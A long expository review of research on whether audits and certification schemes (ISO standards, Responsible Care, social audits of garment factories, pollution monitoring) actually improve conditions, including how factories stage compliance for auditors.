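Gujarat's backchecks worked because a second person could measure the same thing again. A plant's wastewater is much the same ten days later, and the colleges that did the backchecks used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. A social auditor often has to judge things that can't be measured again in this way. If a factory keeps false time sheets, for example, a second auditor who reads them will repeat the first auditor's mistake.

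Random assignment also costs more in some kinds of auditing than in others. A pollution auditor can start at a new plant right away, but a financial auditor may need months to learn a client's books. For such cases, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. That would save money but would give the auditor more time to grow comfortable with the client.

The Gujarat trial lasted only two years, and the paper reporting it warns that backcheckers might eventually start colluding with auditors. In all three places, someone could already penalise a company that ignored the rules, by cutting off its electricity, fining it or taking away its orders. The trials therefore give little idea of what an accurate report achieves when its readers can't impose such penalties.

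None of the trials assigned certificates at random. Researchers have mostly had to study the effects of ISO 9001 and similar standards by comparing organisations that chose to be certified with those that did not.

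## Comparisons of certified and uncertified organisations

Suppose certified plants have 3 injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified plants have 5. If the certified plants already had that rate before they applied, the whole difference is a selection effect. Certification has not made anyone safer, although the certificate can still help a buyer choose a supplier.

Selection can also hide a real improvement. Perhaps the plants that apply for certification start with more injuries, and the audits reduce them from 7 to 5. Anyone who then compared these plants with uncertified ones, which had 5 all along, would conclude that certification did nothing.

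### Looking for a fair comparison

Researchers mostly use two methods, often together. The first, matching, pairs each certified company with an uncertified one that looked similar before certification, for example in industry, size and past injuries. Few companies match exactly on dozens of characteristics, so researchers often use those characteristics to estimate how likely each company was to get certified, and pair companies with similar odds. Matching can only account for characteristics in the data. Two factories may look the same in the data although one has just appointed a director who is determined to prevent accidents.

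In a before-and-after comparison, researchers compare a company with itself, which controls for anything that stays the same, such as a dangerous product. But this also attributes to the certificate the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as new machinery or gradual improvement across the industry.

Combining matching with before-and-after comparison removes more of the bias. If matched plants all start with 4 injuries per 100 workers, and the certified ones fall to 3 while the others fall to 3.5, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of half an injury per 100 workers. The other half of the certified plants' reduction would probably have happened anyway, since the uncertified plants improved by that much. This estimate can still be misleading. A new director may make a factory safer and also apply for the certificate, in which case the certificate did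 not cause the improvement. Or a company may apply after an unusually bad year and then improve because the next year is more normal.

### ISO 9001, jobs and injuries

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The biggest difference was in survival. In one model, a certified company's risk of closing was about a twentieth of that of the similar uncertified company it was matched with.

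It is hard to believe that better quality management caused this. A company that expects to close next year is unlikely to start preparing for a three-year certificate, so the certified companies may mostly be those that already expected to stay open. Levine and Toffel checked whether the uncertified companies were already in financial trouble, and found that the two groups had almost identical credit scores in the year they were matched. But owners often know about a lost customer or a planned retirement before it affects a credit score. The estimate is also based on few closures. Only 94 of the 1,244 companies in the survival analysis belonged to matched groups in which at least one company closed.

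Among the companies that stayed open, sales, jobs, total payroll and average pay grew faster at those with certificates. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

The injury result is hard to interpret because injuries at the adopters and the matched companies were already following different trends. In the years before certification, injury costs rose by roughly 25% at the future adopters and fell by about 4% at the matched companies. The number of injuries followed a similar pattern. Faster hiring does not explain the difference, since both groups had added workers at about the same pace. If the rise at the adopters was bad luck, their injuries would have fallen without certification. But if something was making the adopters steadily more dangerous, certification also stopped that rise, and the small fall understates its effect.

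*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) compares countries rather than organisations, using data on 92 of them from 1993 to 2012. Its argument is that some of the practices that cause product defects also hurt workers, so a company that fixes its quality problems may also make its workers safer. A 1% rise in a country's ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% fall in its rate of workplace injuries. At that rate, doubling the number of certificates would be associated with a fall of a little under 3%. The link was stronger in countries with weak laws on workers' rights.

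National totals can't show whether the certified companies were the ones that became safer. A country that wins more export orders may gain certificates and modern factories at the same time. Still, both studies suggest at most a small reduction in injuries. ISO 9001 is about product quality, so neither study tests ISO 45001, the standard for health and safety at work, or its predecessor, OHSAS 18001.

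### ISO 14001 and pollution

ISO 14001, the equivalent standard for environmental management, does not require a plant to bring its pollution down to any particular level.

*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. The "weak sword" is the enforcement of ISO 14001, because Potoski and Prakash considered both its monitoring and its penalties weak. They still found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. This held after they controlled for each facility's past emissions and violations, and for the possibility that facilities planning to cut pollution were more likely to get certified.

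*Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) reports a less encouraging result from Mexico. It used records on about 80,000 private businesses, of which 298 obtained ISO 14001 certificates between 1999 and 2009. A fine from the federal environmental agency roughly doubled a plant's chance of getting certified over the next three years. Many certified plants therefore had a recent problem with the regulator and a reason to look better, so certification did not simply go to plants that were already clean.

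Blackman then matched the certified plants with similar uncertified ones on 33 characteristics, including past fines, and followed both groups from the year after certification. The agency fined the two groups equally often. This held under five matching methods and when he looked only at large manufacturing plants, which the agency targets for inspection.

Fines were rare, though. The 298 certified plants received an average of 0.023 fines each per year, or about seven in total. Blackman calculated that the data could rule out a reduction in fines of more than 42%, but not a smaller one. The study could easily have missed a one-quarter cut in violations, which would be a respectable result for a management standard. Blackman also had no records of inspections. An equal number of fines could conceal an improvement if inspectors visited certified plants more often, or a decline if they trusted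 the certificate and visited less often.

The other studies that Blackman reviews are just as divided. Japanese manufacturers used fewer natural resources and produced less waste after certification, but in Quebec some kinds of water pollution increased at certified pulp and paper mills. In the United States, King and colleagues found that plants that adopted an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but that having the system certified brought no further reduction. If that is right, the useful part is the work a plant does on its own procedures, and the outside auditor adds little except proof for customers. But a plant might never do that work without the prospect of a certificate, and comparing certified systems with uncertified ones would miss this benefit.

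Results may also depend on where the pollution goes. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, examined toxic releases from American makers of transport equipment. They concluded that encouraging certification might reduce on-site pollution at large firms, but that small firms and off-site pollution might need other incentives or regulation. A regulator that measured only on-site pollution would therefore overestimate the benefits of certification.

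### Why certified plants differ

An average can hide large differences between plants with the same certificate. Where researchers have graded how thoroughly certified plants put ISO 14001 into practice, the thorough ones had better environmental performance than uncertified plants, but the others did not, and neither did certified plants as a whole. Decoupling would produce this pattern, and buyers cannot use the certificate to tell the two groups apart. The pattern does not prove that thorough implementation improved performance, since a well-run plant would probably both implement the standard thoroughly and perform well.

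How closely a certified company follows a standard seems to depend partly on its reasons for doing so. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply. Their choice depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from those customers, and their own abilities. A firm whose customers check only for the certificate therefore has less reason to comply fully.

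The evidence is less clear on whether certification works better alongside strong regulation or as a substitute for it. The comparison of 92 countries favours the second view, since certificates were associated with fewer injuries mainly where the law was weak. The Mexican results fit that view less well, because certification made no detectable difference to fines even though enforcement was weak for most businesses. But Mexico does not clearly show how certification works without a regulator, because the plants that sought certificates were the kind that the agency watched most closely. About 2% of all plants in Blackman's data were fined during the study period, compared with 23% of large manufacturing plants.

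### What the reviews add

Someone who counted published studies would come away much more optimistic. Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017), in *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, searched for research from 1996 to 2015 and kept 94 papers that met their standards. Most of those papers reported benefits:

| Outcome | Papers that covered it | Share that found a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
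| Compliance with regulation | 14 | 100% |
| Use of energy and resources | 13 | 92% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water contamination | 6 | 33% |

But 81% of the papers measured environmental effects by asking people for their impressions, and only 14% used databases such as official registers of toxic releases. When a paper identified its respondents, they usually included environmental managers, who are often responsible for the certified system. Hardly any of the papers used auditors' views. Only 17% addressed people's tendency to give answers that make them look good.

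Boiral and colleagues themselves describe the literature as predictable and optimistic. The unanimous result on compliance is particularly hard to reconcile with Blackman's count of actual fines in Mexico. The share of favourable findings is lower for air and water pollution, which instruments can measure, than for compliance, where a manager's opinion may be the only evidence. This difference in evidence may explain the gap, but this is a guess because the review does not break down each outcome by method. Counting papers also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one.

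The research also comes from an unrepresentative set of countries. Nearly half of the papers were about the United States, Spain or Canada, which together had under 8% of the world's certificates. China and Japan had almost 43% of the certificates, but only 19% of the papers were about them. Boiral and colleagues cite earlier research describing some Chinese certification bodies as unscrupulous. If such bodies are common, the published average could be too favourable for much of the world.

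### Responsible Care, before and after outside audits

The American chemical industry's trade association runs Responsible Care, a programme whose members promise to follow codes on safe production and preventing pollution. The programme had no outside certification in its first years and added outside audits later, so it offers an unusual chance to see what happens when audits are introduced.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, is an early study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's results from a sample of 1,500 chemical companies, adjusted for plant size and product type. Members were reducing pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. Lenox pointed out that membership cost little and that the programme could not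 enforce its rules. A dirty company could therefore join for its image and carry on much as before.

Selection remains a problem, because companies whose pollution was hard to reduce may have been keener to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect its pollution. Comparing companies more and less exposed to such factors resembles an experiment, provided the factors really have no other effect on pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger too found no sign that the programme made plants cleaner, and members' plants polluted more than those of non-members.

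In 2005 the programme introduced third-party certification. If the lack of outside checks had been the main problem, members' emissions should then have started to fall faster relative to those of other plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found no statistically detectable change of this kind. Throughout the period, emissions were falling at both members' plants and other plants, but members' emissions remained higher.

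The study cannot rule out a small effect or one that took longer to appear. But it suggests that adding an auditor to a programme with undemanding rules may not achieve much, even if the auditor is honest. The results cover only pollution, and the programme could have had a different effect on accidents.

Without the comparison group, the same history would look like a success. The industry still reports its progress without one. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that members had cut emissions of sulphur oxides by 45% and nitrogen oxides by 19% since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 of their facilities undergo third-party audits. Emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of facilities reporting them rose by 14%. These may be real improvements, but the figures leave out non-members, so they don't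 show how much of the change would have happened without the programme.

### ISO 27001 and security breaches

The most relevant older certificate for software companies is ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management. Breaches are a natural measure of failure, but companies often improve their security because someone has just attacked them, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies can make good security appear to increase breaches.

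Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used an official survey of Israeli businesses that asked about 20 precautions and about attacks in the previous 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. To get around this, they based an instrumental variable on government security instructions from 2017. They compared 384 firms that said they had fully implemented the instructions with 609 that knew of them but had implemented them only partly or not at all. The first group had probably improved its defences before the period the survey covered.

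The result then reversed, and precautions reduced incidents. The six most basic precautions include two-factor login, encryption and up-to-date software. For a big firm with high revenue that sells online and uses cloud services, adopting all six lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. For a similar group of firms, going from 13 precautions to 18 lowered it from 81% to 58%.

Those figures may be too high. The firms that had fully implemented the instructions used only about one more precaution on average than the other group (15.8 compared with 14.7), yet 42% of them had an incident, compared with 49% of the other group. The extra precaution probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Firms that fully follow official advice are probably more careful in other ways too, such as training staff or responding quickly to warnings. The survey also counted attempted attacks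 that security staff had to deal with as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm from it.

The study tested precautions rather than certificates. A certificate could reduce breaches by getting companies to adopt precautions they would otherwise skip, but companies that already take those precautions would gain little from it.

Norway's electricity grid operators provide more direct evidence on the certificate. According to NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, an analysis of their technical security predicted a significant benefit from ISO 27001 for small operators, no clear effect for medium-sized ones and a negative effect for large ones. Small operators may have had more basic gaps to fill, and large ones may have moved skilled staff from technical work to paperwork, but both explanations are speculative. Among American transport-equipment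 makers, ISO 14001 instead looked more useful at large firms, so company size does not seem to be a general guide to whether a certificate will help.

Studies disagree about how investors react to security certification. Malliouris and Simpson, in *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), studied share prices when companies obtained security certificates, and Gandal and colleagues summarise the finding for ISO 27001 as negative. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports a positive reaction to 111 announcements. Even if the two agreed, they would not show whether certification makes a company harder to attack, because a share price reflects everything investors expect from the certificate, including its cost and the new customers it may bring.

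A student thesis by Pandey examines breaches more directly by comparing certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major incidents. But because the sample includes only breaches, it cannot show how often certified organisations avoid them. Finding that half of the victims were certified would be a bad sign if only a tenth of all similar organisations were certified, but a good sign if nine-tenths were.

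## What thousands of social audit reports show

Researchers studying social audits have records that most studies of certification lack. Auditing firms and clothing brands have let them read thousands of reports, often on condition that the company isn't named. The files list who visited each factory, who paid for the audit, and which violations the auditor recorded, often for the same factory over several years. Researchers can therefore check whether the choice of auditor changes the report, and whether factories improve between visits.

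### Who pays and who visits

Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 suppliers in 66 countries. One large auditing firm carried out all of them between 2004 and 2009, in industries such as clothing, electronics and toys. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

A big or badly run factory will have more violations whoever inspects it, so the researchers compared audits of the same supplier. They also allowed for other differences between visits, such as the year, the number of auditors and how many times the supplier had been audited before.

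| Difference between audits | Change in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent pays, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, not all men | 6% more |
| The team is mixed, not all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor has taken one more training course | 2% more |

When the supplier or its agent paid, the average number of violations reported fell from 6.5 to 5.9. When an auditor was returning, it fell to 6.2. Auditors reported more violations the longer they had worked for the firm, though each extra year added less. Those with training in auditing also reported more, but a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Interviews with auditors suggest that the results on women arose partly because most of the workers were women and spoke more openly to female auditors.

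The firm chose auditors mainly by language and availability, which isn't random assignment but does make it unlikely that the best-trained staff were sent to the worst factories. Buyers nearly always decided who would pay for the audit, and nothing in the interviews suggested that they based this decision on a factory's record.

### Why a reported violation is not a true one

If a factory has ten violations, one auditor might notice eight and report six. If the next auditor reports five, the factory may have fixed a violation, or the auditor may have rushed.

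Short and colleagues treat an audit that lists more violations as a better audit. This is reasonable when comparing audits of the same factory, but a strict auditor may also list trivial or mistaken violations. Counting violations gives child labor the same weight as an unmarked aisle. And nobody went back to these factories to measure conditions independently, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

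The effect of payment looks small compared with the Gujarat result, where the reform roughly doubled the share of readings that auditors reported as over the limit. But that reform changed more than who paid. In the social audits, the same firm did the work whoever paid, and it had a single reputation to protect with the brands. The supplier usually paid because the buyer had told it to, so it was much less free to hire a more lenient auditor the next year. In the earlier inequality, p was probably low even when the supplier paid.

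The 8% also only compares two kinds of report, and both could be far from the truth. If the average factory had 13 violations, auditors paid by the buyer would have missed half of them, and the study would still have found the same 8%. In *Monitoring the Monitors*, a summary of the research, Short and colleagues say it supports the argument against letting audited organisations pay their auditors. It does, but changing who pays would by itself apparently add only about half a violation to each report.

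### When the brand sends its own staff

In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (2023), Palmarozzo and two colleagues analysed about 11,000 audits from a clothing brand that used both its own staff and commercial firms. Comparing the two groups gives a better idea of how much outside auditors leave out. The brand chose and paid the outside firms itself, so payment by suppliers can't explain any difference between the two groups.

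The brand tended to send its own staff to factories with worse records, so Palmarozzo matched audits of factories in the same country and year with similar previous results. The brand's staff recorded 57% more new violations than the outside auditors, an average of about 6.5 compared with 4.3. If those extra violations were real, an outside auditor typically left out about a third of what the brand's staff would have reported.

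The brand's own auditors reported more problems than the outside auditors, although an auditor with no ties to either side is usually assumed to be the most accurate. This may be because the brand wanted to know about the problems. A brand that preferred not to know could presumably get the opposite result from its staff. Palmarozzo could not tell whether the outside auditors made less effort or suppliers told them less. The data also come from only one brand, which cared enough about its audits to share them with researchers.

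Outside auditors did better when their work could be compared with that of the brand's own staff. After the staff began doing a substantial share of the audits in a country, the outside firms' reports on the same factories rose from 2.9 new violations to 3.7. Competition made vehicle inspectors in Chile and New York more lenient, but drivers there could choose a lenient garage, whereas these suppliers had to accept whichever auditor the brand sent. Whether competition among auditors helps or hurts may therefore depend on who chooses the auditor.

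Changing the auditing firm also helped. Palmarozzo compared each case with sending a new lead auditor from the same firm. A firm that had never audited the factory recorded 1.3 more new violations, a firm that had audited it at some earlier time recorded 0.7 more, and a returning lead auditor recorded at least one fewer. This last effect is much larger than the 4% drop that Short and colleagues found for returning auditors. However, their count included old violations that the factory had still not fixed. A returning auditor can easily copy those from the last report, but seems to miss new problems.

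### Audits by video

Palmarozzo also compared remote audits with on-site audits, using 35,247 audits from 2019 to 2021. These were audits of management systems, mostly against ISO standards, not social audits. Auditors did 39% of them remotely, by video call and shared documents.

Remote audits found 25% fewer violations than on-site audits, an average of 1.18 compared with 1.58. The drop was largest for requirements that auditors usually check by looking around the site, where the average fell from 0.77 to 0.35. It fell less, from 1.30 to 1.04, for requirements they check mainly by reading documents. The drop was also larger for teams than for auditors working alone, possibly because colleagues in different places find it harder to compare notes.

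The pandemic pushed most of these audits online, so the format probably had little to do with how well a site was run. Sites may have been quieter than usual, though Palmarozzo compared each site with itself and adjusted for the pandemic. A social auditor would probably lose at least as much by working remotely. It is hard to spot a blocked exit when the manager is holding the camera, and harder to know who else is in the room when asking a worker about unpaid overtime.

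### Whether factories improve

In Short and colleagues' data, compared with a supplier's first audit, the second recorded about 0.9 fewer violations, the third 2.2 fewer, and the fourth 2.8 fewer. This pattern could come from real repairs or from factories learning what to hide, which the next section discusses. The data also had no comparison group of unaudited factories to show how much conditions would have improved without audits.

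*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), by Richard Locke and two colleagues, is one of the best-known studies of change over time. It used Nike's audits of over 800 suppliers in 51 countries. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) lists it among several studies in which compliance improved overall. But Locke and his colleagues concluded that monitoring alone had limited results, and that conditions improved more where suppliers also got help with scheduling work and raising quality. Late orders and faulty batches lead to overtime, so a factory that plans better may not need to break the rules on hours.

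Sarosh Kuruvilla, who studies labour relations at Cornell University, doubts that the reports are good enough to measure progress. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' review of Kuruvilla's 2021 book says that in some countries more than half of the audits were unreliable. Kuruvilla also disputes that existing incentives will make suppliers comply, and that complying with a code will improve workers' lives. *New academic research finds many audits are unreliable* (Judd and Kuruvilla, 2020) argues that clothing brands' efforts to police their suppliers are not working. If half of a country's reports are unreliable, a brand can learn very little from whether reported violations there are falling steadily or staying flat.

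Some suppliers seem to improve more than others. Hugill and colleagues studied audits from 66 countries to find out why. Suppliers were more likely to improve if they faced outside pressure, for example from a free press or local campaigners, if their auditors were highly trained, and if the buyer took a cooperative approach to monitoring. Auditors' training made more difference when the buyer took that approach, which fits the idea that a good auditor can teach managers how to fix problems.

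Palmarozzo describes a later version of this research as showing more improvement after audits announced in advance, so "cooperative" in the finding on cooperation may largely mean that the factory knew the date. Advance notice gives a factory time to make repairs, but also time to make conditions look better than they are.

### What happens when a factory fails

A policy change at the retailer Gap allowed a much better test of cooperation. Until 2016, a factory that failed Gap's audit got more help to correct its problems but was in little danger of losing orders. From mid-2016, Gap's purchasing staff also warned failing factories that they could lose Gap's orders. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) examines the effect of a failing grade before and after this change in over a thousand factories.

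The researchers compared factories that had narrowly failed with factories that had narrowly passed. Near the pass mark, luck largely decides the grade. A power cut may have caused extra overtime that week, or a worker may have left boxes in front of an exit. Auditors could record over 700 different violations and did not know the final score until they entered the results in a computer, so nobody could easily push a factory's score just past the pass mark. The two groups should therefore have been very similar except for their grades.

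Under the cooperative approach, failing an audit made almost no difference to a factory's next score. The estimated effect for 2010 to 2014 was a fall of about 1 point, and the data were consistent with anything from a 4-point fall to a rise of less than 2. After Gap added the threat, failing raised the next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made the factory 22 percentage points more likely to pass.

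Factories could have fooled Gap's auditors, or the auditors could have been generous to factories that were trying. Amengual and Distelhorst checked this with audits by Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's finance arm, whose inspectors come unannounced and don't answer to Gap. Those audits also showed no improvement before the threat and a large one after it. The second estimate rests on only about 40 audits, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain, but the result makes it less likely that the improvement was purely cosmetic.

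This experiment-like comparison tests the effect of the failing grade and its consequences. It doesn't test the effect of the audit itself, because the factories that narrowly passed were audited too and may have fixed things as a result. It is still strong evidence against the idea that telling a factory about its problems and offering help is usually enough.

In 2015 and early 2016, when failing an audit had no detectable effect, 64% of the factories that failed passed their next one. Many had probably just had a bad week when they failed. A brand that published the 64% as proof that its programme worked would be crediting the programme with improvement that came from luck.

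The threat worked on factories that had sold to Gap for at least six years but had no detectable effect on newer suppliers. Gap often buys more than a third of a factory's output, so losing its business would hurt. Palmarozzo found that factories supplying another large retailer were also more likely to fix a violation if they sold a larger share of their output to the retailer, or if the retailer had many other suppliers to turn to. A factory can ignore even an excellent auditor if the brand that sent them buys only 2% of its shirts.

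Buyers seem more willing to punish factories for poor conditions than to reward them for good ones. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) matched audits to purchase orders at a retailer with a strong reputation for its work on labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped some of the worst, but it did not give more orders to factories that treated their workers better. A manager supplying that retailer spends money on compliance to avoid being dropped, and has little reason to spend more once that risk seems low.

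### Fire extinguishers, wages and unions

A fall in total violations can hide problems that haven't improved, because audits have many more checklist items for some problems than for others. In the auditing firm's checklist that Short and colleagues used, health and safety had 28 items. Seven dealt with emergencies, such as blocked exits and missing first-aid supplies, five with fire safety, eight with toilets and eight with the work floor. A factory could fix several of these violations in a week, and so lower its total, without changing anyone's pay.

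These are also the cheapest things to fix. For example, a factory with 500 workers might spend $2,000 once on fire extinguishers, but $60,000 a year to pay each worker an extra $10 a month that it owes them. An auditor can see the extinguishers but has to work out the missing pay from the factory's own records. Hugill and colleagues cite earlier studies in which health and safety improved faster than freedom of association, the right to form and join unions.

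Wages have been a persistent problem. *Pakistan wage audits failing to protect garment workers, report says* (Swagath, 2026) describes a report that wage audits in Pakistan's clothing factories were not protecting workers from underpayment. A factory with low wages can also pass an audit without deceiving the auditor, if the auditor only checks wages against the legal minimum. Baptist World Aid, an Australian charity, assesses what more than 500 clothing brands do about labour and the environment. *Footwear, surf brands trail on ethics* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 93% of the companies had policies on these subjects, but 87% could not show that any facility in their supply chain paid a living wage. The charity said its measures of living wages had been flat for years.

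Auditing union rights is a different problem because the buyer may not want the auditor to succeed. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* draws on 805 factory audits from 2002 to 2010. It argues that companies worry more about workers' rights to organise, bargain and strike, since these limit managers' control and do nothing for the company's reputation. The lack of a union rarely makes the news, unlike child labour, which is a scandal for the brand.

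The research has a similar gap. Short and colleagues left union rights and dormitories out of their count because auditors applied the rules on them only to some factories or interpreted them differently from country to country. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Jordan* covers a report that social audits in the country miss the restrictive and unsafe conditions in which migrant garment workers live. So no analysis of these violation counts can show whether workers can organise or leave their dormitory at night.

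### The case for audits

Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that audits make factories physically safer. A clear exit can save lives even if the people using it are underpaid. At the retailer Palmarozzo studied, auditors eventually marked as fixed 68% of the roughly 48,000 violations they had a later chance to check. The share eventually fixed may be higher, because some factories were still working on their problems when the data ended. But auditors marked only 66% of major violations as fixed, compared with 76% of minor ones, and these figures rely on the same kind of auditor who may have missed a third of the violations.

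Buyers' codes may also have benefits that don't appear in audit reports. Kim (2013) did fieldwork in Vietnam's clothing and shoe factories, where enforcing the codes caused conflict and much evasion. Yet enforcing them could also make people more aware of labour law and strengthen that law's enforcement. A code could therefore help even when it is decoupled from what factories actually do.

The claim about basic safety is plausible, but nobody has tested it well. Safety faults are easy to see and cheap to fix, and other studies found that they improve faster. Gap's results show that improvement is possible, but its scores combined safety with pay, hours and everything else. The improvement also came only with a threat. After Gap introduced it, factories that failed an audit averaged 0.8 of the most serious violations at that audit and 0.2 at the next. As before, some of that fall was probably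 luck. Their total violations also fell, from about 22 to 16.

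## Advance notice and staged compliance

Factories know the dates of many social audits in advance, so they can repair a machine guard or send underage workers home before the auditors arrive. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) distinguishes between announced audits, where the factory knows the date; semi-announced audits, where it knows only the period in which the auditors will come; and unannounced audits, where it knows neither.

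### What factories do with a warning

Human Rights Watch interviewed 20 current or former auditors, 23 representatives of suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers in Myanmar and India. Most spoke only on condition of anonymity. People with complaints about auditing were probably more willing to talk, so the interviews are better evidence of which tricks exist than of how common they are.

Auditors described consultants who prepare factories for a visit by altering records, coaching workers, clearing exits and unlocking doors for the day. One experienced auditor thought such firms were especially common in China. Another, who works in Thailand and Myanmar, said coached workers claim to work eight hours a day with no overtime. This auditor then asks whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday, which can reveal whether they were working that day.

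*Hidden Harm* (2021), by Transparentem, a non-profit that investigates supply chains, relies mainly on interviews with workers. Since 2016, Transparentem has interviewed hundreds of workers in India, Malaysia and Myanmar, away from work and without their employers' knowledge. It found evidence that most of the nearly 20 factories and spinning mills it examined had deceived auditors. But its investigators did not ask everyone about audits, and the subject often came up by chance, so the interviews don't establish what share of workers had seen a staged audit. Three manufacturing groups in India and one factory each in Myanmar and Malaysia denied deceiving auditors.

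At almost every site in India and Myanmar, workers said that managers hid young employees or kept them away during audits. Several workers at one Indian mill said that managers locked those under 18 in a room until the auditors left. Other young workers hid in a cellar or a pump room, and in Myanmar some hid under parked container trucks. In India the hiding lasted from ten minutes to eight hours. A factory can do this without weeks of notice if it has enough time between the auditor's arrival at the gate and the start of the tour.

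Workers often go along with the deception because they expect to lose their jobs if the factory loses its orders. A few in Myanmar also said managers paid workers for good answers, with payments at one factory of between two and six times the daily minimum wage. Gap's threat to withdraw orders made failing factories improve, but such threats also give everyone at a factory a reason to mislead the auditor.

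### Bangladesh, where audits are constant

*Assessing the Impact of Social and Environmental Certifications Programmes* (Islam, 2026) surveyed 384 workers from 25 factories in Ashulia, a garment district near Dhaka. The researchers chose workers they could reach rather than a random sample, and in six months of trying they interviewed only two factory owners and two auditors. Much of the evidence on deception comes from group discussions with workers and from meetings with 30 trade union leaders, who have their own disputes with the factories.

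Workers and union leaders said factories usually learned of surprise audits beforehand. Some factories had contacts who tipped them off, and one union leader said drivers sometimes warned managers that auditors were coming. A manager at Fair Wear, an organisation that works with brands on factory conditions, said some factories keep up to four sets of pay records. One brand may cap overtime at two hours while another allows more but bans work on holidays, so the factory prepares a false record to suit each. Workers also alleged that owners paid auditors on the spot to drop a finding.

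Most of the employers and senior managers disagreed, saying that audits were generally unannounced. One argued that with a warning, "we would have simply been ready". *The Audit Charade*, an analysis by FEMNET, the German women's rights group that advised on the study, describes most of the audits as announced. Both accounts may be partly right, because the factories averaged eight or nine audits a month, and managers who expect an auditor most weeks are hardly surprised when one comes. Workers in one discussion group said managers even announced imaginary buyers over the loudspeaker to keep them working through weekends.

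FEMNET also reports on regular surveys of about 1,600 workers from 54 factories in the same area, interviewed outside the factories. In these surveys, 31% said they regularly worked more than 60 hours a week, and 12% said they earned less than the minimum wage. But 99% said there was no child labour at their factory. Workers interviewed in safety do not report only problems, and hidden teenage workers like those found in India and Myanmar may be rare at large Bangladeshi exporters.

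Even an unannounced audit can miss problems that occur at another site. According to FEMNET, factories avoid the cost of treating waste water by sending the work that uses the most water to smaller subcontractors. An auditor who arrives at the main factory without warning will find a treatment plant with less waste water going into it.

Factories also differ in what they want from an audit. In The Daily Star's *Proper audits can ensure social compliance in the RMG industry*, Danish and Bangladeshi researchers describe case studies of ten garment factories. Wood (2025) reports that the team visited nine factories and interviewed over 40 compliance managers and workers. Some factories did the minimum, made themselves look better for visits and tended to make informal arrangements with auditors. Others used audits to find things to improve. The better factories all belonged to Better Work, the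 programme whose unannounced inspections confirmed Gap's results. The programme may have improved them, or it may have attracted factories that were already well run.

Estimates of how often deception happens are rough. Transparentem cites a 2018 survey of 203 auditors in which 40% described meeting workers who seemed coached. An auditor who had met such workers in only one factory out of a hundred could be among that 40%. In a 2016 survey at 18 garment factories in Myanmar, 20% of workers said someone had told them to hide children during inspections. The Myanmar survey is more direct evidence of deception, but it covers few factories in one country.

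### Measuring the difference

To find out how much a foreseeable inspection misleads, researchers need measurements from times when nobody is inspecting. Many monitors that check whether US counties meet federal limits on particle pollution run only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days.

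The air around these monitors contained on average 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on other days. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared at sites where a monitor had closed. Weather does not follow the government's six-day monitoring schedule, so this pattern is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring.

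The EPA penalises counties rather than factories for breaching these limits, so local governments have a reason to help. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more likely in areas with many wood-product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can more easily choose when to run.

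Pollution monitors can also be switched off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 American monitors for strategic shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

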